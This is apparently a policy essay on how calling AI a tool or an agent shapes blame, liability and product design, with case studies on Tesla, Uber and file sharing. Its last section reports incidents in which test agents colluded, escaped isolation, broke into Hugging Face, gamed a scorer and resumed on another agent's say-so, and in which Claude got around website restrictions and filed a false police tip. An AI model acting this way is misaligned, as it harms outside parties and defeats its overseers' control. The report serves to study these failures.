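Larger differences appear when researchers change what the AI does. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies, with 50 people in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In all of them, a user and an AI contributed to a theft from hacked bank accounts. The second study varied who chose the goal and the method, and participants rated on a 100-point scale how far each had caused the losses:

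| What the AI decided | User's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the user told it to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| The method; the user only asked it to make money | 51 | 80 |
| The goal and the method | 48 | 78 |

Letting the AI choose the method made a big difference, but also letting it choose the goal had no significant further effect. People may therefore see a system as responsible for its actions even at moderate levels of autonomy. Blame ratings followed the same pattern.

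The fourth study added a developer who had either ignored safety test results or skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both cases. Mentioning the developer lowered the user's ratings, especially when the AI had chosen the method, but barely affected the AI's. Since the developer was careless in both versions, the study doesn't show how people would judge a developer who had tested their product properly.

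*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports a similar shift in a story about a flawed legal decision. Liu and Li divided 300 adults among three versions of the story. When the AI only searched and organised documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at an average of 5.6 out of 7. When the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors, the reviewer's rating fell to 3.9, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. Participants didn't rate the developer's responsibility.

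These two papers suggest that a developer can't rely on the word "tool" to keep blame on the user of a highly autonomous system, because people will probably notice if the system picked the method.

The conflicting results on wording are easier to understand side by side:

| Study | What people read | What the researchers changed | How people assigned blame | Effect of agent or human-like wording on the maker |
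|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | A story about art | Wording and the AI's behaviour | Ratings and a division of money | More responsibility |
| Petersen and Almor | A story about medical harm | Mostly grammar | Separate ratings | Less in a regression, but not on average |
| Joo | Stories about moral violations | A name, a personality and hobbies | Shares of 100%, or separate ratings | Less with shares, no clear change with ratings |
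| Hou and colleagues | Several pages of general articles | Wording throughout | Rankings | Little or none |

The strongest manipulations, in the art and Tony stories, had clearer effects than the changes in grammar, but they shifted the maker's blame in opposite directions. Nobody has yet tested art, injury and financial loss using the same story and the same measure of blame, so it's hard to tell whether the results differ because of the subject or the method.

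None of these experiments tested juries, regulators or repeated exposure. Jurors hear evidence for days, receive legal instructions and argue about the verdict, and regulators can demand internal documents. Someone who uses a product called an "agent" every day for a year may come to think of it differently from someone who reads one page about it.

Joo's division of 100% most resembles how juries split fault between defendants. In the earlier heating case, cutting the developer's share by six percentage points would save the developer about $30,000 of a $500,000 loss, if every defendant paid its own part. But in the experiment, about four of the points taken off the company's share went to the AI. A court can't make software pay, so a jury would have to give those points to someone else, possibly the developer.

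### Sold as a colleague

Agent language in advertising may attract blame and raises what consumers are entitled to expect, so a developer that cared only about blame might avoid it. OpenAI uses it freely in its 2 December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which describes its Dots agents as personal assistants that "can take on ongoing responsibilities" and "find ways to help before you ask". The terms of service make the user responsible for supervising Dots and for what they do.

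In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Even in an advertisement for proactive help, OpenAI kept a confirmation step before the agent deals with the shop.

OpenAI's pages for business customers also combine independence with control. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) promises agents that can keep working "even when you're not", within permissions that the organisation sets. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for "putting AI agents to work". These agents take approved actions and escalate problems. Businesses apparently want software that works unattended, but also want assurance that it will do only what they allow.

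Some start-ups go further and sell AI as staff. Cognition launched its programming agent Devin in 2024 as "the first AI software engineer", and Artisan advertised its automated sales representatives on billboards that read "Stop Hiring Humans". This language can help companies charge more, because a buyer compares the price of a tool with that of other software but may compare the price of an "employee" with a salary.

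A company can honestly praise an agent's initiative while making the customer supervise it, much as a temp agency does with the people it sends to offices. But almost all buyers see the advertised promise of help "before you ask" and don't read the contract that makes them responsible for supervision. Users who believe the promise will supervise the agent less, which raises the expected harm.

Calling an AI a "colleague" might not move blame off the user, though. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people on mistakes by two-member teams at a bank, in which a human worked with either an AI or another human. In the first, participants imagined that their own team had discriminated against loan applicants. They rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 if their teammate was an AI and 41 if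 it was a person. Across the experiments, participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this effect to perceived autonomy, since participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human. The effect would suit developers, who could market an AI as a colleague and still have users accept the blame when it fails. But the experiments compared an AI colleague with a human colleague, not with a tool, so they don't show how the word "colleague" itself affects blame. If the explanation is right, the effect should shrink as agents visibly do more on their own.

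Shoppers may be less forgiving than the imaginary bank staff. Forrester's *When things go wrong with a commerce task* reports that more than two in five consumers would blame the AI service if a purchase went wrong, the most common answer. Forrester also reports that OpenAI ended Instant Checkout and left checkout to partners, and speculates that AI companies are realising that handling the whole purchase is risky. If so, fear of blame affected a product's design. OpenAI soon returned to payments, launching ChatGPT Wallet in November.

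### Tool AI and the pressure to build agents

AI safety researchers were arguing about the commercial pull towards agents long before agents were on sale. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a research group that warned about superintelligent AI had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user.

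In Karnofsky's account, tool AIs and agent AIs both start by calculating which action would best achieve a goal. A tool then tells the user what that action is and what would probably happen, while an agent carries it out. He saw no reason why a very powerful AI couldn't be a tool in this sense, like Google Maps. His "tool" is therefore a design with little autonomy, whereas people can also frame a system that does almost everything itself as a tool.

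Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen developed it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), with two arguments:

- **Agents are better at acting.** A person who has to read and approve each step slows the system down. A company that removes the person can do more work at lower cost, so it will tend to beat a competitor that doesn't.
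- **Agents are also better at thinking.** A system that can choose its actions can choose what to look up, which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem. Even a company that only wants good answers therefore has a reason to build something like an agent.

Events have largely supported Gwern. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that answered questions. About two weeks later, an independent developer published Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly prompted the model for the next step towards a goal and carried it out. It often got stuck, but it showed how little extra software it takes to turn a tool into an agent. The second argument has held up too, since AI companies now routinely let their models search the web and run code to answer better.

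Claude Code's switch to auto mode closely fits the first argument. With manual approval, it had worked much like Karnofsky's tool, proposing a command and waiting for the user, and the constant stops were disruptive. But testers also approved dangerous commands, which shows a weakness in Karnofsky's proposal unrelated to competition. A tool that leaves decisions to the user can't be safe unless the user is able to judge its advice.

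### Muse and Dots

The launches of 2026 suggest that demand for agents is strong. Meta released its personal agent Muse in August, and *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. Opening an account takes little effort, so this figure doesn't show how many people let Muse do anything important. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive expects the agent to earn more per user than the company's apps. This is a forecast made to investors, but it does explain why Meta wants the agent.

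OpenAI announced Dots and a $500 monthly plan on 29 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Nine weeks later it opened Dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan, which *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents as part of the same contest with Meta. The December announcement also extended Dots to the European Economic Area, a week before the EU's revised product liability rules begin to apply. Those rules evidently didn't deter OpenAI from entering the market, though it may have adjusted the product in ways it hasn't disclosed.

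TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Dots appeared less than a day after OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Dots run on the existing GPT-6 Astra, and each has its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI therefore held back a more capable model while giving an older one more autonomy. The older model may well have been safer, so the two decisions don't contradict each other, but they show that a company can be cautious about capability and still expand autonomy.

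Strong demand can outweigh liability. In the earlier model, a developer that paid for all the harm chose the version that asks users only about consequential actions. If demand raised the revenue of the version that never asks from 16 to more than 21, the developer would choose that version instead, while still paying for all the harm.

That outcome would be fine if the extra revenue reflected extra value to customers. It would be worse if the revenue came mostly from taking a rival's customers, because the rival's loss would cancel much of the gain but the added harm would remain. Meta and OpenAI compete for the same users, but the published figures don't show how much of their growth comes from taking rivals' customers.

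### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a way to keep much of the benefit without building more agents. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. The system would be built to understand the world without pursuing goals in it.

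Such a system could help human researchers and also supervise agents. For example, before the heating agent switched off the boiler, software could use the Scientist AI to estimate the probability that the shutdown would injure someone. If the probability exceeded a fixed limit, the software would block the command without depending on the landlord, as a confirmation prompt does.

Gwern's arguments also apply to Scientist AI. If it can predict the results of actions, someone could ask it which action would best achieve a goal and connect the answer to a program that carries it out. A company that sold only answers would also miss the revenue that agents bring in. Using Scientist AI to supervise agents is more promising commercially, because a company can sell the guardrail together with the agent.

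Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in donations. Commercial developers have adopted simpler guardrails, such as the automated checks in Claude Code's auto mode and Meta's Sentinel. These are not Scientist AIs in Bengio's sense, and they inherit any blind spots of their underlying models. Their adoption suggests that companies will pay for automated supervision if it lets them remove human supervision.

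### Claims of autonomy that weren't true

The commercial appeal of autonomy also tempts companies to claim more of it than they have. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million from investors, telling them that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help except in unusual cases. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand.

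The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, brought a milder case against Presto Automation in January 2025. Presto said its drive-through ordering system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the regulator found that the vast majority of orders had needed human help. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, acted against DoNotPay, an online service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". DoNotPay had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer, and it agreed to pay $193,000. California's motor vehicle regulator has made a related complaint about Tesla's product names.

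These cases limit agent framing only slightly, because they concerned specific claims that regulators could check, such as how many orders a machine had handled. US law usually tolerates vague praise, so a company can probably call its product a "super-competent colleague" without proving it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more exact term, "agentic tool", for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while humans set its objectives and limits. The term describes Dots fairly well, but it would be dull in an advertisement and doesn't specify which humans are responsible.

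A company accused of exaggerating its product's autonomy can tone down the claim, or it can make the claim true by removing the people who were doing the work. Either would end the deception of investors and customers who paid for automation, but removing the workers also removes a safeguard, because the hidden workers at Nate and Presto could catch a wrong order before it went through. Rules against exaggeration make descriptions more accurate, but they give a developer no reason to prefer the more cautious product. They can improve safety more directly when a company advertises a safeguard. If it promises that its agent always asks before spending money, and the agent often doesn't, the promise is as deceptive as a false claim of autonomy, and the honest remedy is to fix the confirmation step or stop advertising it.

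## Earlier industries in which a legal label changed the design

Companies were designing products around legal classifications long before AI agents existed. For carmakers, Uber and the makers of file-sharing software, the law distinguished between supplying something that other people used and being responsible for the result. Under the earlier model, such a distinction should restrain a product only if the company has to leave users in real control to be treated as only a supplier. The products these companies built are a test of that prediction.

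### The line between level 2 and level 3

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation in six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road and steps in when necessary |
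| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Can look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and reaches safety by itself if something fails | Nothing, while the conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do and what it expects of the driver, so a higher level doesn't always mean a more capable car. Tesla's Full Self-Driving can handle city streets, but it is level 2 because Tesla requires the driver to watch the road. In the US, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways at up to 40 mph, yet it was level 3 because the driver could look away.

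Courts don't have to follow these engineering definitions when they divide blame. S&P Global (2026) treats level 3 as the point where the manufacturer becomes liable, while Reuters' *GM, Honda Among Automakers Pushing Toward Level 3 Eyes-Off Driving* (2026) describes responsibility at that level as murky. Still, a carmaker that has told drivers they can look away will struggle to blame them for doing so.

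### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Tesla commercial said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. In court, Tesla argued that the driver of a level 2 car is in control and responsible for what happens. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from a case about a crash that killed a third party, records both descriptions.

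On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor warned him about them. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

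Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had admitted that he wasn't looking, and that he knew Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving. Bloom refused, because a crash can have more than one cause and there was evidence that Tesla's design had encouraged drivers to rely on the car too much. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a country road. Over three months, the car had also locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and driving on.

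In August 2025, a jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The victims' losses came to $129 million (Hoodline, 2026), so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025).

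Tesla wanted the level 2 label to spare it all liability, but the verdict assigned it a third of the fault, and punitive damages raised the amount it owed to almost twice the whole loss. One verdict is a poor guide to what Tesla can expect on average, however. Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023), and it has settled other cases privately. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes a confidential settlement in September over a Model S that hit a fire engine. The judge in that case had allowed a claim that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements misled drivers.

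Bloom upheld the *Benavides* verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal (2026)), and Tesla has appealed. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups argue that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding three more: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera that monitors the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They warn that companies will respond by offering fewer safety features. The worry is reasonable for braking, since a car that brakes for imaginary hazards can cause a crash behind it. It is less convincing for location limits, which would have restricted Autopilot rather than added to it. The victims' lawyers also had evidence that General Motors was already using such limits in 2019.

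### New monitoring and a new name

Tesla first checked drivers' attention mainly through the steering wheel, and in 2021 it also began using a camera inside the car. In December 2023, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, found a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority", Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update. The update added alerts and suspended drivers from Autopilot if they repeatedly ignored them. An expert for the victims thought the update would probably have kept McGee off Autopilot on the day of the crash. But Tesla still didn't restrict the system to suitable roads, and NHTSA opened a new investigation after recording 20 further crashes.

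The recall came 20 months before the *Benavides* verdict, so the regulator is a more likely cause than the jury. The verdict also did not obviously make Tesla stricter. In December 2025, Musk said that a new version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. That would relax supervision while the system stayed at level 2, with the driver still responsible.

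California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The administrative judge had written of an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity", according to Electrek (2026), and had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV gave Tesla 60 days to drop "Autopilot". By February 2026, Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided a suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to make clear that a driver must supervise.

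There is good evidence that the name mattered. In a 2019 survey of about 2,000 drivers, Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, compared the names of five level 2 systems without mentioning the brands. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using the system, against 33% or fewer for each of the other names. The survey measured beliefs, not behaviour. McGee said that Musk's claims hadn't influenced his purchase, although he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

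The DMV's case changed what Tesla called its products, but the effect on safety is harder to judge. Electrek reports that Tesla stopped offering Autopilot in the US in January, and calls the resulting shift towards Full Self-Driving convenient. Buyers who want automated steering may therefore get a system that has a more accurate name but does more by itself.

### Drive Pilot and the retreat from level 3

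Mercedes took the opposite approach in March 2022, when it said it would accept liability for crashes caused by malfunctions in its level 3 technology (WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology*). According to Thatcham Research's *Mercedes-Benz to accept liability for accidents when Automated Driving System engaged*, the promise didn't cover drivers who had "failed to comply with their duty of care", which could include ignoring a request to take over. Two lawyers, Nelson and Niehaus (2022), called the commitment "practically illusory" for American consumers. To help settle disputes over liability, the car records when control passes between the driver and the system, according to a Mercedes-Benz manual.

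Mercedes's Drive Pilot reached customers in late 2023 and was the only system for privately owned cars in the US that let drivers look away from the road. Mercedes withdrew it in January 2026 (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). BMW is dropping its level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved its level 3 programme in 2025. Mercedes and BMW are now promoting advanced level 2 systems that work in many more places but need a driver who pays attention.

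S&P Global attributes the trend partly to liability and says the newer systems appeal to customers "without crossing the liability threshold". But none of the three companies gave liability as its reason in these reports. BMW's head of development said demand was too low for level 3 to be profitable. Stellantis cited cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited consumer interest, and Mercedes cited the value to customers and the need to certify the system state by state. These explanations are plausible, because Drive Pilot cost €6,000 to €7,000 in Germany and for years worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h.

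Cost and demand depend partly on responsibility, though. Regulators set low speed limits for level 3 because nobody would be watching the road, and the limits made the product less useful. WardsAuto reports that the sensors and computers in Mercedes's new level 2 system could also support level 3, with backup systems for steering, braking and power as the main addition. A carmaker can leave those out at level 2 because the driver is the backup. The classification therefore affects how the company builds the car, even if fear of lawsuits isn't the main reason for choosing a level.

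Some carmakers still plan to sell level 3 systems. Ford intends to offer one from 2028, and Harber (2026), in *Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM*, gives the same year for the Cadillac Escalade IQ. Honda has also announced plans, and Mercedes is developing a faster version of its own system. These carmakers expect drivers to pay for time they can spend on other things, which level 2 can't legally offer. The evidence suggests that the line between levels 2 and 3 makes level 3 more expensive and delays it, but that carmakers will accept responsibility if they think the product will earn enough.

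### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Staying at level 2 would be good for safety if a supervised system were safer than an ordinary car. In studies of Nissan and BMW cars published in 2024, IIHS and an affiliated institute found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. They considered it separately from features such as automatic emergency braking, which do prevent crashes. Some Nissans with partial automation crashed less, but the difference also appeared on slow roads where drivers would rarely use the automation, so something else about those cars was probably responsible.

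This is better evidence than Tesla's own safety reports, which compare cars on Autopilot, often on highways, with cars in general. But it doesn't cover the newest systems, and it can't show whether the driver caused a particular crash, as a driver in Texas apparently did. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down before the car hit a family's home.

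Drivers using a Level 2 system must watch a machine that usually works, which people do badly, and they end up in the moral crumple zone when they fail. In another 2024 assessment, IIHS rated 11 of 14 partial automation systems poor on safeguards such as monitoring the driver's eyes and hands. Making drivers legally responsible for supervising doesn't ensure that manufacturers will help them do it.

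BMW's new system can change lanes by itself once the driver confirms with a glance at the mirror. This keeps the driver responsible, and it is better than an ordinary confirmation prompt because approving the lane change also makes the driver look in the right direction.

Robotaxis, by contrast, have no driver to blame. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo chose the data and the method, and its cars run on selected roads with expensive sensors. Still, Waymo can hardly pass responsibility to a user, and it has built a highly autonomous product with a good safety record, so full liability doesn't have to lead to low autonomy.

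### Uber's features in California

Uber describes itself as a technology platform and its drivers as independent contractors, who don't get an employee's minimum wage, overtime or sick pay. In 2018 the California Supreme Court adopted a stricter test for this label, and a law called AB 5 applied it more broadly from January 2020. Under the test, a worker counts as an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade.

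Uber responded by changing its app, as the dates show.

| Date | The law in California | Uber's app in California |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | The governor signs AB 5 | Drivers can't set prices |
| January 2020 | AB 5 takes effect | Drivers see the destination and estimated fare before they accept a ride, and Uber starts testing driver-set prices at a few airports |
| Summer 2020 | The state is suing Uber for misclassifying drivers | Price-setting spreads beyond the airports |
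| November 2020 | Voters approve Proposition 22, which makes the drivers contractors if the company meets easier conditions | Both features remain |
| Spring 2021 | Proposition 22 is in force | Uber ends price-setting and shows destinations in advance only to drivers who accept enough rides |

The evidence of Uber's motive is unusually direct. In January 2020 it told customers that it was making changes because of a new state law. It made them in the state where the law applied, and withdrew them within months of winning the vote on Proposition 22, on which it and other gig companies had spent about $200 million. The terms of Proposition 22 also fit this explanation. To treat drivers as contractors, a company must let them choose their hours, refuse individual rides and work for competitors, but it doesn't have to let them set prices.

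Uber gave a different reason for withdrawing the features, saying that a third of drivers were declining more than 80% of the rides they saw, which made the service unreliable. The pandemic had also left it short of drivers by the spring of 2021. Those problems explain why Uber disliked the features, but not why it had introduced them in one state and kept them until the vote. The simplest explanation is that they were worth keeping only while they helped to support the contractor label. Uber began showing drivers destination information in much of the US in 2022, which suggests that this feature had some commercial value apart from the label. Price-setting is therefore better evidence that the label affected the design.

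AB 5 worked like the strict label in the earlier model, because Uber had to give drivers some real control to have a chance of keeping them as contractors. Proposition 22 made it easier to keep them as contractors, and Uber took back some of that control. Drivers gained and then lost the power to refuse bad fares in advance, while riders faced more refusals and less predictable prices. The case shows that a company can quickly redesign software to fit a legal test and just as quickly reverse the changes, though it offers little evidence about safety.

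### Napster and *Grokster*

Napster, which Shawn Fanning launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster ran a central index for finding them. Record companies sued, and Napster relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision about Sony's video recorder. That decision is a legal version of the tool label because it protects companies that sell a product with substantial lawful uses, even if some buyers use it to infringe copyright.

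In February 2001, the Ninth Circuit held that Napster was probably liable because it knew about specific infringing files, its index helped people find them, and it profited from users it could have blocked. Napster shut down its service that July.

The ruling increased the legal risk for companies that knew about infringement and had control over their users, so it favoured designs that gave them neither knowledge nor control. Grokster and StreamCast distributed free software that let users' computers search one another without an index run by the companies. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit found them not liable for that reason. Grokster couldn't remove an infringing song when a record company reported it, and its users could have continued sharing even if Grokster had closed.

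In 2001, Fred von Lohmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who later helped defend StreamCast, published a guide to copyright law after *Napster*. He advised developers to choose between total control and none, to consider whether they could plausibly deny knowing what users did, and to prefer selling software to running a service. The trial judge who ruled for Grokster and StreamCast in 2003 noted that the companies "may have intentionally structured their businesses to avoid secondary liability".

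The timing is weaker evidence here than it is for Uber, because Gnutella, a decentralised network that StreamCast later used, appeared in March 2000, before any court had ruled against Napster. Engineers also had their own reasons to build decentralised networks, which were cheaper to run and harder to shut down. The litigation probably made an existing design more attractive to companies and investors.

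In June 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Grokster's victory in *MGM v. Grokster*, and Grokster closed that November. The Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product to promote infringement and shows that aim through its words or other active steps. As evidence, the justices cited that the defendants had courted former Napster users, had made no attempt to filter copyrighted files, and earned more advertising money as use grew. They added that a failure to filter wouldn't be enough by itself to make a company liable.

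This test depends on the company's purpose, so a developer can't escape it just by giving up control. But a developer that stays quiet about its purpose can still benefit from the design. BitTorrent, another decentralised system, survived the *Grokster* ruling partly because its creator hadn't marketed it for piracy.

The decentralised designs left users with more risk. Between 2003 and 2008, the record industry sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 people for sharing music. No company could remove harmful files from the networks. In 2006, Kalafut, Acharya and Gupta studied LimeWire, a popular file-sharing program, and found malware in 68% of the programs and compressed files that its searches offered for download. Napster had avoided much of this danger by handling only music files, so decentralisation doesn't explain the whole figure.

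### What doesn't carry over to AI agents

Level 3 and AB 5 gave companies a legal threshold to design around. AI agents face several different tests, such as the FDA's conditions for medical software and the question of who wrote a piece of text. No general rule shifts responsibility to the developer at a particular level of autonomy, so developers have no general threshold to stay just below. If lawmakers set one, developers could probably respond faster than carmakers, because an agent can stop asking for approval without added hardware such as a second steering system. In that respect, agents are more like Uber's app than Drive Pilot. Anthropic, for example, made auto mode the default in Claude Code with a software change.

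Crashes are also easier to trace than most agent errors. The police and safety regulators investigate deaths on the road, and cars record what happened. Even so, the judge in *Benavides* sanctioned Tesla because a researcher recovered crash data that the company had said didn't exist, Electrek reports. An agent that buys the wrong eggs or deletes a file may injure no one, prompt no investigation and leave no log outside the developer's control, so the threat of a verdict like Tesla's should affect its developer much less.

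Uber's case was about pay and working conditions, and the drivers who gained control wanted to use it. But many people use an AI agent to avoid making each decision. Giving them more control may satisfy a legal test without changing what happens, because they may approve dangerous commands, as testers did.

The file-sharing companies profited directly from the conduct that copyright owners complained about, whereas a developer gains nothing when its agent deletes a customer's database. Liability for inducement would therefore not cover most agent accidents. Today's popular agents also run largely on the developer's servers, so their makers, like Napster, can see what is happening and stop it. A developer that wanted to be in Grokster's position could release an agent that runs entirely on users' computers and sends no data back. It would know less about the harm and might be less liable for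 it, but it would be unable to switch the agent off.

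## When an agent causes harm and no customer gave the order

Framing an AI as a tool assumes that somebody was using it. In the earlier cases, the user was a shopper, a landlord, a driver or a person typing requests to Grok. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their AI systems had got into other organisations' computers during tests the companies were running themselves. No customer had agreed to supervise those systems or clicked "approve".

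### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with fewer safeguards than its public products because the company wanted to know what they were capable of. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal system and exploited security flaws to get online. Over several days from 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

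In a joint investigation, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board (METR, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that 700 of them joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the exercises. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. But they had misunderstood the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

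Some agents refused to take part. Another wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and stopped. When a different agent posted "GO" on the message board, the agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation and carried on, even though the other agent had no more authority than it did.

An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't realise what the messages meant. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

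OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected its own customers' data. But according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers, who had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the period they examined, 7 to 13 July. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its report, so most of what is known about the company's failures comes from the company itself.

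### A false tip to the police

In Anthropic's first incidents, which were similar but smaller, its models got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic called Claude's actions "misaligned" but stressed that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to its exercise and hid nothing. Anthropic thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

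Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, makes that reassurance less convincing. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Working around a website's restriction is much less serious than breaking into a company, and Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but this behaviour wasn't confined to hacking tests.

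| Incident | How the company described the actor | What it changed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | "OpenAI models" at first, later also "agents" | Required monitoring of the models' reasoning, isolated tests more strictly, paused some training and held back its largest planned run | Training agents to work in teams; it announced no new limits on what its products do alone |
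| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | "Claude", "the models" | Added an automatic check that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person | Ordinary use, where it expected no similar behaviour |
| Anthropic, real websites | "Claude", and "unintended model actions" in the title | Suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations | Internet access outside evaluations, although some of the actions had occurred in internal use |

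Anthropic described its new check in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

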